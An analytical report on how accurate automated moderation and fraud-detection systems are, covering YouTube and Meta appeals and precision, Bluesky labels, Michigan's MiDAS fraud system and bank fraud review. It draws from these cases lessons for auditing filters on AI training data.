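YouTube reversed half of the removals that people appealed. That share is an unreliable estimate of the software's error rate, because only 2.9% of removals led to an appeal, and people with a good case are more likely to appeal than spammers are.

The true error rate is almost certainly higher than 1.4%, because that figure leaves out wrongful removals that nobody appealed. Some uploaders won't have noticed or cared. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* reports that 42% of the removed videos had no views. YouTube also gave uploaders less reason to appeal. A removal can bring a strike against the channel, but in this period YouTube issued no strike for a video that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident the video broke the rules.

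Appeals therefore leave about 11.1 million removals unexamined, and the appeal figures don't show how many of those were mistakes. If one in a hundred was, the true overall error rate was 2.4%. If one in ten was, it was 11%, and YouTube wrongly removed nearly 1.3 million videos.

Comparing the two quarters is more informative, since the same kinds of people presumably appealed in each. Both reinstatement rates doubled, so the software alone probably made more mistakes per removal than software and reviewers had made together. But when YouTube dropped the human check, it also began removing a wider range of videos and put extra staff on appeals. People stuck at home may also have uploaded different videos. Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the increase came from the missing reviewers.

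YouTube also says that in an ordinary quarter its reviewers clear "millions" of videos that software has flagged. If that means at least two million in a quarter with 5.6 million removals, at least 25% of the flags were wrong and reviewers caught the mistakes. This is probably a better measure of the reviewers' contribution than the appeals are.

### What successful appeals can prove

Appeals can still put a lower bound on the number of mistakes a platform made. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, worked out what can be inferred from appeals. All three work at Meta, but the paper is theoretical and contains no results from any platform.

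Suppose software removes *D* posts and the platform later reverses *R* of those removals on appeal. Some reversals aren't real admissions of error, for instance because the user supplied new evidence or the platform was being generous. If these make up a share *e* of the reversals, then

wrongful removals ≥ (1 − *e*)*R*.

The true number of mistakes can't be below this bound, no matter who appeals, though it may be far above it if few people do. So a biased sample of complaints can show that a claimed error rate is too low, even though it can't be used to estimate the rate.

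A platform that promised an error rate of at most *t* has broken its promise if (1 − *e*)*R*/*D* is greater than *t*, where *D* is the number of removals, *R* is the number of reversals and *e* is the share of reversals made for reasons other than admitting an error. In the paper's example, a platform promises at most 3% errors, removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. The platform has broken its promise unless more than 36% of the reversals were made for reasons other than admitting an error.

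YouTube made no such promise in 2020, but its figures would have refuted one of 99% precision unless more than 29% of the reinstatements didn't count. They would not have refuted a promise of 98%. (This assumes that the videos reinstated in the second quarter were also removed in that quarter, which the bound requires and the published totals don't establish.)

User reports put an upper bound on recall in the same way. If a platform correctly removes at most a million posts and then admits, after users report them, that it missed 140,000 others, its recall was at most 87.7%.

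Agarwal and colleagues show that checking appeals against the platform's own audit doesn't test the moderation. If an audit finds that at most 2% of removals are wrong, and successful appeals alone amount to 3% of removals, then either the audit is wrong or the two counts cover different posts. But if the moderation gets worse and the audit measures the decline correctly, the two figures will still agree and nobody gets a warning. The platform therefore has to set a target error rate beforehand, independently of the appeals.

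A platform can also keep *R* low by refusing appeals, so a small number of reversals is no evidence of good moderation.

Under Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform may let software make the original moderation decision, but it must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and not by automated means alone. According to European Commission figures cited by Agarwal and colleagues, users contested about 165 million decisions in two years, and platforms reversed about 30% of them. The Act also makes platforms publish error rates for their automated tools, but it requires no target and does not define accuracy. A platform could therefore define accuracy as the share of decisions it did not reverse, and improve the figure by rejecting more complaints.

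### Meta's figures since January 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would remove less from Facebook and Instagram in order to make fewer mistakes. Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that one or two in every ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been wrong. It was removing millions of posts a day, so this could mean hundreds of thousands of wrongful removals daily, not counting its actions against large spam attacks.

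Meta switched off the automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and in some cases required several layers of review. It reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%.

The digital rights organisation SMEX objected that this was partly a by-product of removing less. The objection is correct but incomplete. A platform that removes a million posts with 85% precision makes 150,000 mistakes. If it removes half as many with the same precision, it makes 75,000, even though each removal is just as likely to be wrong.

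Removing less also had a downside. Meta estimates that violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% of views on Facebook at the end of 2024 to about 0.09% in early 2025, and it attributes part of the rise to its effort to make fewer mistakes. The estimate reached 0.20–0.21% by the second quarter of 2026, though Meta attributes the latest increase to world events.

Meta has also published its precision since the third quarter of 2025. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (Meta, 2025) puts it at more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (Meta, 2026) gives figures of around 91% and 92% by the end of June 2026. Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted in the third quarter of 2025. That is not very reassuring when there are hundreds of billions of posts, since 0.1% of 200 billion is 200 million.

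The companies made all of these measurements themselves. In *Precision* (2025), Meta says its own labellers audit a sample, sometimes with a second person and a tiebreaker. It acknowledges that the labellers make mistakes and that the sample covers most, but not all, of its enforcement.

A platform's overall precision can also be high even when one of its filters is bad. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam posts a quarter but fewer than ten million posts for violence and incitement. If it removed 300 million spam posts with 95% precision and 8 million violent posts with 60% precision, its overall precision would be 94%, although two in five removals for violence would be wrong. Meta measures its mistakes separately for each kind of harm, but the headline figures don't show the differences.

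Averages over time can also hide short spikes in errors. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug in late 2025 briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals. One careless reviewer couldn't cause an increase that large, because each reviewer handles only a tiny share of the posts.

### Replacing reviewers with language models

Meta had begun testing language models as moderators by early 2025. One use was to take posts out of the reviewers' queue when a model was highly confident they were harmless, which left reviewers more time for the rest. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) sets out a much larger move to "AI-first enforcement", in which a new system takes over an area of moderation once it has consistently outperformed existing methods in tests.

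Meta (2026) also said it would rely less on outside moderation firms. People would still write the policies, evaluate the systems and make the decisions with the most serious consequences, such as those on account-closure appeals and reports to the police. Software would take over the repetitive review of graphic material, which also spares reviewers from seeing it. It would also take over areas such as scams and drug sales, where offenders keep changing their tactics.

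The company supported the change with results from its own early tests. One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, none of which any review team had caught. Another found twice as many posts offering or seeking sex as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The announcements give no sample sizes, and companies tend to announce the tests that went well.

By June, language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten for some kinds of content by the end of the year. An insider quoted in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* said the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a fast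 rollout.

On 25 November 2026, the Guardian published similar complaints from Meta employees. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports their claims that the systems miss nuance, especially outside English, and take down posts that should stay. The employees also said that some teams had shrunk to half their former size and that users now find it harder to get a mistake fixed. Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations.

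The 13% reduction is modest and comes from Meta's own tests. If reviewers were wrong in 100 of every 1,000 removals, the new systems would be wrong in 87. Meta doesn't say how many posts it tested, in which languages, or who decided what counted as a mistake. The heise article had already reported the same two figures in June, so they may be of little use for judging how the systems performed as the rollout continued.

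The employees and the company could both be right. A system that does better on average can still do worse in Turkish or on satire, and a test of single decisions doesn't measure how hard it is to reverse a wrong one. Meta's precision figures give no sign that wrongful removals had become more common overall by June, but a problem confined to a few languages wouldn't show up in them.

The outside evidence is weak. bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) mentions that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. These counts depend on how many people have heard of the group and don't separate wrongful takedowns from justified ones. Results broken down by language and type of harm would be far more useful, but only Meta can supply them.

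### How much hate speech a team of moderators can cover

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) measured how well software and people could divide the work of moderating hate speech. The study began with all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022. Trained native speakers labelled 540,000 of them in eight languages, with three people judging each tweet. On average, 0.29% of the tweets were hateful, and 80% of those were still online five months later.

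None of the classifiers was accurate enough to use alone, because at every threshold they either flagged a lot of harmless text or missed much of the hate. Even among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest scores, 38% were merely offensive, meaning they contained swearing or aggression but did not attack a protected group. The classifiers also confused people who expressed hate with people who quoted it. GPT-5.1, which received instructions but no examples, caught much of the hate, though with very low precision. Newer models may do better, but only up to a point, because the annotators agreed only moderately with each other.

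The scores were still good for choosing which tweets people should review. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. In a million tweets, reviewers would read 32,000 and find about 1,450 hateful ones. That is one in 22, compared with one in 345 in a random sample. Automatically removing everything in the top 3.2% would delete more than 30,000 tweets that aren't hateful.

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated such a queue. They ranked tweets by combining each tweet's hate score with the attention it received in its first ten minutes, so that moderators would first read tweets that were both suspicious and spreading. This is close to the cost-based escalation described earlier, with attention as a rough measure of *H*. They measured the share of people's engagement with hateful tweets that early removal would have prevented.

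With the number of moderators the platform reported, the simulated teams prevented 24.5% of the exposure on average across six languages. They made a real difference in English, French and German, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained practically unmoderated. About 1,000 moderators could prevent most of the exposure in German, but Arabic needed at least ten times as many for a comparable result, because there were more tweets and the classifier ranked them less well. Languages with weaker filters therefore need more reviewers, but they often get the fewest.

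Preventing 80% of the exposure in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, or roughly $66 million on its 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion. Across all eight languages, it would have cost 7.9%, or about $400 million. Tonneau and colleagues describe their assumptions about reviewing time as cautious, so the real costs could be lower.

The paper concludes that hate stays online because platforms spend too little on moderation, not because detection is technically impossible. The simulation supports this for text, but it covers a single day, and its staff numbers come from a November 2023 report, after Twitter had changed owners and become X. The 24.5% is therefore an estimate of what the later staff could have done with the earlier tweets.

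### Quick labels and slow labels on Bluesky

The social network Bluesky publishes every label its moderators and software put on posts, so outsiders can check them. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi et al., 2026) examines about 10.7 million labels from 2025 and uses the delay between a post and its label to distinguish labels applied by software from those applied by people. Software applies the label "porn" within seconds, while the label "rude" typically takes more than a week because a person has to read the post, often after another user has reported it. Bluesky's transparency report largely confirms this division.

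The team sampled 1,000 labelled posts, about 111 for each of nine kinds of harm. Two researchers judged whether each post was harmful, and a third decided when they disagreed. The researchers agreed with Bluesky on 83.7% of the posts. The table gives the results for some of the labels.

| Label | Applied mainly by | Median delay | Researchers agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Porn | Software | 5.5 seconds | 100% |
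| Sexual | Software | 6.2 seconds | 86% |
| Graphic media | Software | 4.9 seconds | 80% |
| Threat | People | 10.8 days | 89% |
| Intolerant | People | 13.0 days | 67% |
| Rude | People | 8.4 days | 51% |

The overall 83.7% weights each kind of label equally, but about 70% of the labels are "porn". Weighting the results by how often Bluesky uses each label gives a precision of about 95%. As with Meta's spam, a large, easy category raises the average.

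To measure recall, the researchers also read 1,000 random posts. They judged 27 to be harmful, and Bluesky had labelled only 6 of these, a recall of 22%. With so few harmful posts, the true recall could plausibly be between about 11% and 41%. Bluesky had labelled 6 of the 10 harmful posts of the kinds that software handles, but none of the 17 that would have needed a person, presumably because nobody had reported those 17.

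Singh and colleagues examined what the software misses by finding the most similar unlabelled image for each of 336 labelled images. In 36 of the unlabelled posts, Bluesky's software had missed something harmful. For 22 of these, the classifier had detected the problem but scored it below the threshold for a label. For the other 14, it had given a high score to a category that Bluesky's rules don't use. Sending reviewers the posts that scored just below a threshold would not have uncovered those 14.

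Moderators also use labels to correct the software. Bluesky has a milder label for drawings and other art with sexual themes, and moderators have mostly applied it when artists appealed because the classifier had treated their work as pornography. The researchers agreed with 95% of these labels. This is human-verified correction in the strict sense, with moderators using artists' complaints to find the classifier's mistakes.

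### Moderators make mistakes too

The researchers agreed with 90.3% of the labels that software had applied and 75.5% of those that people had applied. People get the harder posts, so the lower figure doesn't mean that they are worse moderators than software. The researchers also saw each post by itself, while Bluesky's moderators may have read the whole conversation. Most of the posts labelled "rude", "intolerant" or "threat" were replies. Across all labels, agreement was 90.9% for posts that started a conversation and 71.5% for replies. Some of the 24.5% of labels applied by people that the researchers disagreed with must be the researchers' own errors.

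Meta's reports happen to show how much reviewers' judgments depend on their training. At the end of 2025, the estimated share of Instagram views that went to nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta attributes the apparent rise to better training and procedures for the people who label the samples. If that is right, labellers had been missing about a third of what they would have counted with the better training and procedures.

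The independent bodies that settle disputes under the Digital Services Act also provide some evidence. In the first half of 2025, they reviewed more than 1,800 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of closed cases, according to Commission figures that Agarwal and colleagues cite. Only a few determined users take a dispute that far, so the rate can't be applied to other decisions. But the platforms had stood by these decisions, which suggests that a second review inside the company doesn't catch every mistake.

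The software can also learn human mistakes. Meta trained its language models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise, and it compares the models' decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. If those reviewers share a misunderstanding, the comparison won't reveal that a model has learned it.

### What a post reveals by itself

Automatic removal has worked best on these platforms where the evidence is in the post and people largely agree on the rule. A pornographic photograph is pornographic whoever posts it. In the audit of Twitter, being a scam raised a tweet's chance of removal by 29 percentage points and being adult content by 17, while being hateful made little or no difference. (Some of that gap may reflect the platform's priorities, and some of the removed tweets were probably deleted by their authors.)

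Insults and threats are harder to judge because the same words can be an attack, a joke between friends or a quotation from someone else's abuse. A reviewer can tell these apart only with the rest of the conversation and some knowledge of the people in it. Without that context, a reviewer is little better than a classifier and costs much more.

Software can sometimes use context better than a person can. In one of Meta's examples, somebody logs in to an account from a new place, changes the password and edits the profile. Each step looks harmless to a person who reviews it in isolation, but a system that checks all three together can recognise a stolen account. The need for context is therefore not always a reason to involve a person. Software can quickly combine information in the platform's records, but a person is needed when the missing context is a reader's knowledge of a language and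 a community.

The consequences of a mistake also matter. YouTube and Meta let software take steps they can easily reverse, but they are more careful with lasting penalties. YouTube withheld most strikes when no person had reviewed the video, and Meta still has people decide appeals from users whose accounts it has closed.

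## What fraud detection shows, and how far it applies to training data

A wrongful finding of fraud can lead to someone losing their home, whereas a wrongly deleted video is a nuisance to most people. Banks, shops and government agencies therefore have more reason than a social network to have a person check what software flags. Judging from their records, the check seems to achieve much less when that person relies on the same faulty information as the software.

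### How Michigan's software found fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to find people who had claimed benefits dishonestly. Under state law, fraud requires both an overpayment and an intentional false statement or omission. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020), describes how the software handled a typical case:

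1. It compared a person's benefits with the wages their employer had reported for the same quarter.
2. If the employer hadn't listed the wages by week, it divided them equally among the 13 weeks.
3. If the person had both wages and benefits in that quarter, it flagged the case and sent a questionnaire.
4. It recorded intentional fraud if the person didn't reply within 10 days (14 by post). It did the same if they ticked certain answers, such as "I needed the money", even if they also denied giving false information.
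5. It demanded the money back with a penalty of two to four times the amount. If the person didn't pay, their tax refunds and wages could be seized.

Suppose a cook earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses the job and honestly claims benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would have recorded wages of $500 for each of the 13 weeks, so the cook would appear to have been working while claiming benefits. One real claimant's file shows exactly $733.45 for each of 13 weeks.

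A missing reply was weak evidence too. MiDAS looked back over six years of claims, so the questionnaire often went to an online account that the person no longer had reason to check. Letters often came back as undeliverable, and the software kept sending more to the same addresses.

### Four figures for the error rate

The agency stopped making automatic findings of fraud in August 2015 and later reviewed the old ones. It published results during the review, so sources cite several error rates.

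| Findings reversed | Cases reviewed | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | 22,427 of 53,633 | By January 2017 |
| 47.5% | 14,454 of about 28,000 with some staff involvement | May 2017 |
| 85% | 40,195 decided by computer alone | August 2017 |
| 44% | 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator | August 2017 |

The 93% comes from the first part of the review, in which the agency reversed 20,965 findings (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). Others, including Carr in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, repeat it as the error rate of the whole system. The 47.5% is also a partial result (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

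The figures of 85% and 44% come from the completed review, described in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Together they mean the agency reversed about 44,100 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. The total excludes 4,955 cases that people had already settled by appealing.

### What the gap between 85% and 44% can show

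Nobody assigned the cases at random, so we cannot conclude that investigators halved the error rate. For example, some cases began when an employer objected to a claim, and investigators may have had more evidence in those than in cases that rested on an unanswered questionnaire.

The division between the two groups also changed. In January 2017 the agency said staff had some involvement in all of the roughly 30,000 cases still to be reviewed. By August it said only 22,589 cases had gone to an investigator, although the total had grown. The agency had also once estimated that about 14.8% of its findings were potentially automatic, but in its final figures 64% were in the computer-only group.

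A reversal also doesn't always mean that the accused person was innocent. The reviewers overturned every finding based on a failure to reply, whatever the person had done. A federal report found that most of the fraud cases it examined were based on a failure to reply, which could explain much of the 85%. The agency says most of its reversals involved people who had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. MiDAS may therefore have been fairly good at finding overpayments, but it had no way to judge intent.

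### Why investigators still got so many wrong

Averaged wages were the largest known cause of reversals, accounting for 72% of them in the partial review of cases with staff involvement. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer could supply weekly figures, and many employers didn't. Excluding these cases leaves 1,924 reversals and 7,582 upheld findings, a reversal rate of about 20%. This is only a rough estimate of how investigators would have done with better data, but it suggests that one bad input caused more than half of the problem.

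An agency spokesman told WDET (*Feds say Michigan Must Reopen Unemployment Fraud Cases*) that the system was fine and employers had provided inaccurate information. That may be partly true, but it doesn't justify the process, because a careful investigator would have received the same information. Other evidence never reached the investigators. Government Technology, a trade magazine, reports that the move to MiDAS lost or corrupted some records. By the spring of 2014, claimants were showing judges documents that disproved the accusations. They had already sent these to the agency, which hadn't considered them.

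Investigators could also apply the same if-then rules as the software, and some "human involvement" was clerical. In one case the U.S. District Court examined, an employee typed in a claimant's old answers and opened the investigation, and the software closed the case about four hours later. An agency employee still swore that she had decided the case herself. The consultants who recommended automation wanted to overcome the staff's reluctance to find fraud, so the system's designers had little interest in a second opinion.

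The 2017 reviewers did better partly because they looked for new evidence. In 15% of the reversals in the partial review, they had reached the claimant and learned something that wasn't in the file. The agency has since agreed to obtain wage records that it can match to particular weeks, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017).

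### How a card payment reaches an analyst

Online shops usually divide payments into three groups by fraud score. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes a large shop whose model scores payments from 0 to 1,000. Software approves everything below 500 (82.1% of payments) and declines everything above 617 (3.2%). Analysts judge most of the rest and can pass a doubtful payment to a senior colleague. The cost rule recommends the same arrangement, with review only for the uncertain middle group.

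The researchers had three of the shop's professional fraud analysts judge past payments from the middle group, about 15% of which were fraudulent. The table compares 500 payments judged from the transaction details alone with 500 judged when the analysts could also see the model's score.

| | Details only | Details and score |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments caught | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Legitimate payments wrongly declined | 18.7% | 12.0% |
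| Precision of the declines | 30.7% | 42.0% |
| Passed to a senior colleague | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Average time per payment | 79 seconds | 51 seconds |

So experienced analysts missed half the fraud, and most of the payments they declined were legitimate. Approving every payment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were. But the researchers estimate that a missed fraud costs the shop three times the value of the payment, while a wrongly declined payment costs 0.8 times its value. If all payments were the same size, approving everything would lose about 13% of the possible revenue. The analysts lost about 9%, so their work was still worth something before counting their time. (Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, though these results hardly flatter the product.)

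### Thousands of alerts, nine reports

Banks looking for money laundering review far more false alerts. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes how fixed rules flag unusual transactions and an analyst decides whether each one is harmless, needs watching or should go to a full investigation. Replacing the rules with machine learning is still largely an aspiration, according to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025).

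GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, studied the costs of 11 banks in 2018. One of them reviewed about 7,000 alerts, investigated 60 and reported nine to the authorities, or about 0.1% of the alerts. GAO warns against generalising from these banks, but *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) also cites a high rate of false alarms, over 98%.

Review time varies just as much. A bank that mostly reported customers for splitting up cash deposits spent less than two hours on each report, while another spent about 80 hours on each of two cases of suspected fraud involving older customers. A developer who estimates one average review time for all flagged documents could make a similar mistake, since a biologist may need an hour to review a virology paper and an annotator may need ten seconds to review an insult.

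Gerlings and Constantiou (*Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, 2022) followed a European bank that was trying to reduce its investigators' workload. The bank kept its rules but had a model score some of the simpler alerts. In one trial, software closed the alerts with the lowest scores, which cut the investigators' work by about 20%. In another, people still decided every alert but could see whether the model rated it high, medium or low risk.

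### Do reviewers follow the score?

In interviews, one of the bank's investigators said that seeing a high priority "influences me quite a bit". Another thought a low score might help some colleagues but could also bias them towards closing the alert. Gerlings and Constantiou conducted 23 interviews, all at one bank. The interviews show that investigators feel the influence, but not how often it leads them to a wrong decision.

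In the payment experiment, analysts asked a senior colleague for help 63% less often when they could see the score, and they said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time, up from 12%. They caught no more fraud but wrongly declined fewer customers, so some of the confidence was justified. But all three analysts worked without the score first, so practice may explain part of the change.

An earlier experiment at the same shop, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), found that accuracy fell from 62% to 51% when analysts saw the score. It used only 200 payments for each condition, and the researchers had set the share of fraud at half, which is far from what analysts normally see. The later experiment did not reproduce the drop. In both experiments the score made people faster, but its effect on accuracy is uncertain.

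Amarasinghe and colleagues also tried showing analysts which details had raised or lowered the score. With one kind of explanation, analysts said they were sure 36% of the time, but they took longer and their decisions were no better. They did about as well when the "explanation" listed random details. Showing reviewers why a filter flagged a document may therefore make them more confident without improving their decisions.

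### Fifty simulated analysts

If reviewers copy the filter, paying for more of them won't help much. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) provides a dataset that can be used to test this. It combines artificial bank account applications, modelled on real ones, with the decisions of 50 simulated analysts, each with particular weaknesses. It also limits how many cases each analyst can handle in a batch, a constraint that most research on learning to defer had ignored.

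In the simplest system the researchers tested, software declines the 5% of applications with the highest scores. It assigns those with the next-highest scores to analysts at random until no analyst has time left, and accepts the rest. The researchers added up the mistakes, counting each missed fraud as about 19 wrongly declined applications.

| Who decides | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 918 |
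| With a mixed team of analysts | 746–768 |
| With analysts who mostly follow the score | 813–816 |

The analysts who followed the score still helped, but their team cut the cost by only about two thirds as much as the mixed team did. Letting the mixed team review 50% of applications instead of 20% made almost no difference. The extra applications had low scores, so they probably contained little fraud.

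Alves and colleagues also tried sending each application to the analyst least likely to get it wrong. For the mixed team, this worked slightly worse than assigning applications at random, perhaps because the training data had too few frauds to show who was good at what. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) proposes a newer method for dividing cases among a team. The analysts in FiFAR are formulas, and the researchers, most of whom work at Feedzai, stress that simulated analysts can't replace data from real people, so the experiment is better evidence of how such systems behave than of how large the savings would be.

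### Nobody disputes a blocked payment

A shop learns that it has approved a fraudulent payment when the cardholder disputes the charge. If it declines a payment, there is no charge to dispute, and it may never learn whether the customer was honest. Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because the decision determines which cases get a label. A shop that retrains its model only on approved payments learns little about the kinds of payments it always blocks, so a bad rule can last for years without any evidence that it is wrong.

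The shop can fix this by approving a small random share of the payments it would normally block. Suppose it would block 32,000 payments and lets through one in a hundred of them, or 320. If 240 of those are fraudulent, the precision of its blocking is about 75%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. When the shop retrains the model, it should count each of the 320 payments a hundred times, since each stands for a hundred that it would have blocked.

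Collecting this information would cost the shop $36,000, based on 240 frauds at $50 each and the cost estimate above. It could save money by releasing large payments less often, as long as it gave the ones it did release more weight afterwards.

A bank can have people check a share of its software's decisions, though it can't ethically test its rules by ignoring likely money laundering. The bank in Gerlings and Constantiou's study did something similar when it had dedicated investigators look at the alerts its model had closed. Their check could still miss crimes, because they could judge only whether an alert looked suspicious. Money laundering has no direct victim to complain, and the bank rarely learns what became of the cases it reported.

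For training data, reviewing deleted documents works better than putting a random share of them back into the corpus. Nobody would dispute the restored documents the way customers dispute fraudulent charges, and it would be very hard to trace a model's later behaviour to any one of them. But a person can read a deleted document and judge it directly, whereas a reviewer may never be able to tell from the details of a declined payment whether the customer was honest. To make this review possible, the developer only has to keep a copy of what the filter removed.

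### Where documents differ from people

Nobody can appeal on behalf of a document the way a person can appeal a fraud finding, but this difference matters less than it seems, because most wrongful decisions would have stayed hidden if nobody had gone looking for them. Only about 7% of the Michigan findings were settled on appeal, even though the penalties were enormous, and YouTube's users appealed about 3% of removals in the spring of 2020. The Michigan appeals did give an early warning that a developer doesn't get about a filter, since judges were noticing problems with MiDAS more than a year before the agency switched off its automatic findings.

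The two cases differ far more in how much harm a single mistake does. According to Carr, people whom MiDAS wrongly accused lost homes and cars and went bankrupt, and in 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 of them. Losing one web page usually harms nobody, so even a filter with MiDAS's error rate could be worth using against sufficiently dangerous text. The Michigan case is therefore a poor argument for having people read every flagged page in a pretraining corpus. It is more relevant to a small safety dataset, where each example matters much more.

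Mistakes also become hard to reverse at different times. A platform can restore an account in seconds, so it can keep correcting mistakes as complaints arrive. Michigan set out to refund more than $20.8 million, but it couldn't give people back the years they had spent in debt. A developer can easily put a document back until training begins, but afterwards has to train the model again or at least train it further, as Stability AI did when its filter had removed too many pictures of people. A developer should therefore do most of the checking before the training run.

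Fraudsters also change their behaviour to avoid detection. For example, US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so money launderers split large sums into smaller ones. A few people who write web pages try to plant harmful text, but most don't know or care about a developer's filter. An audit of a training-data filter should therefore stay valid for longer than an audit of a fraud model, as long as the developer doesn't change the filter or the source of the data.

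### What developers can take from these cases

Michigan's investigators relied on the same wage data as the software, and a reviewer of training data can similarly be misled by the same text as the filter. Suppose the software that extracts text from web pages drops the headings and quotation marks from a court judgment. A threat quoted in the judgment then looks like the author's own, both to the classifier and to anyone reading the extract. Adding a second reader won't help if that reader sees the same extract. Reviewers should be able to open the original page, and it seems sensible to hide the filter's score until they have made a first decision.

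Limited reviewer time can also turn a flag into a removal without anyone deciding on it. Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news site run by a think tank, reports from a state audit that Michigan's agency had about 800,000 open fraud investigations in December 2022. The agency hadn't paid the claims in nearly 80% of them. Having a claim on hold is much the same as having it refused for someone who needs the money for rent. Similarly, a flagged document that is still waiting for review when training starts is left out of the model. The developer should use the cost rule to decide in advance which unread documents to keep and which to remove, so that the outcome doesn't depend on the length of the queue.

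A random check could have exposed MiDAS within weeks. The software made about 1,800 findings a month without an investigator. If the agency had picked 100 of these at random in the first month, telephoned the claimants and asked their employers for weekly wages, it would probably have learned that between 78 and 92 of the findings were wrong. But if the checkers had used the averaged wages and treated silence as guilt, they would have confirmed nearly all of the findings. An audit of deleted documents likewise needs people who can look beyond the evidence the filter used.
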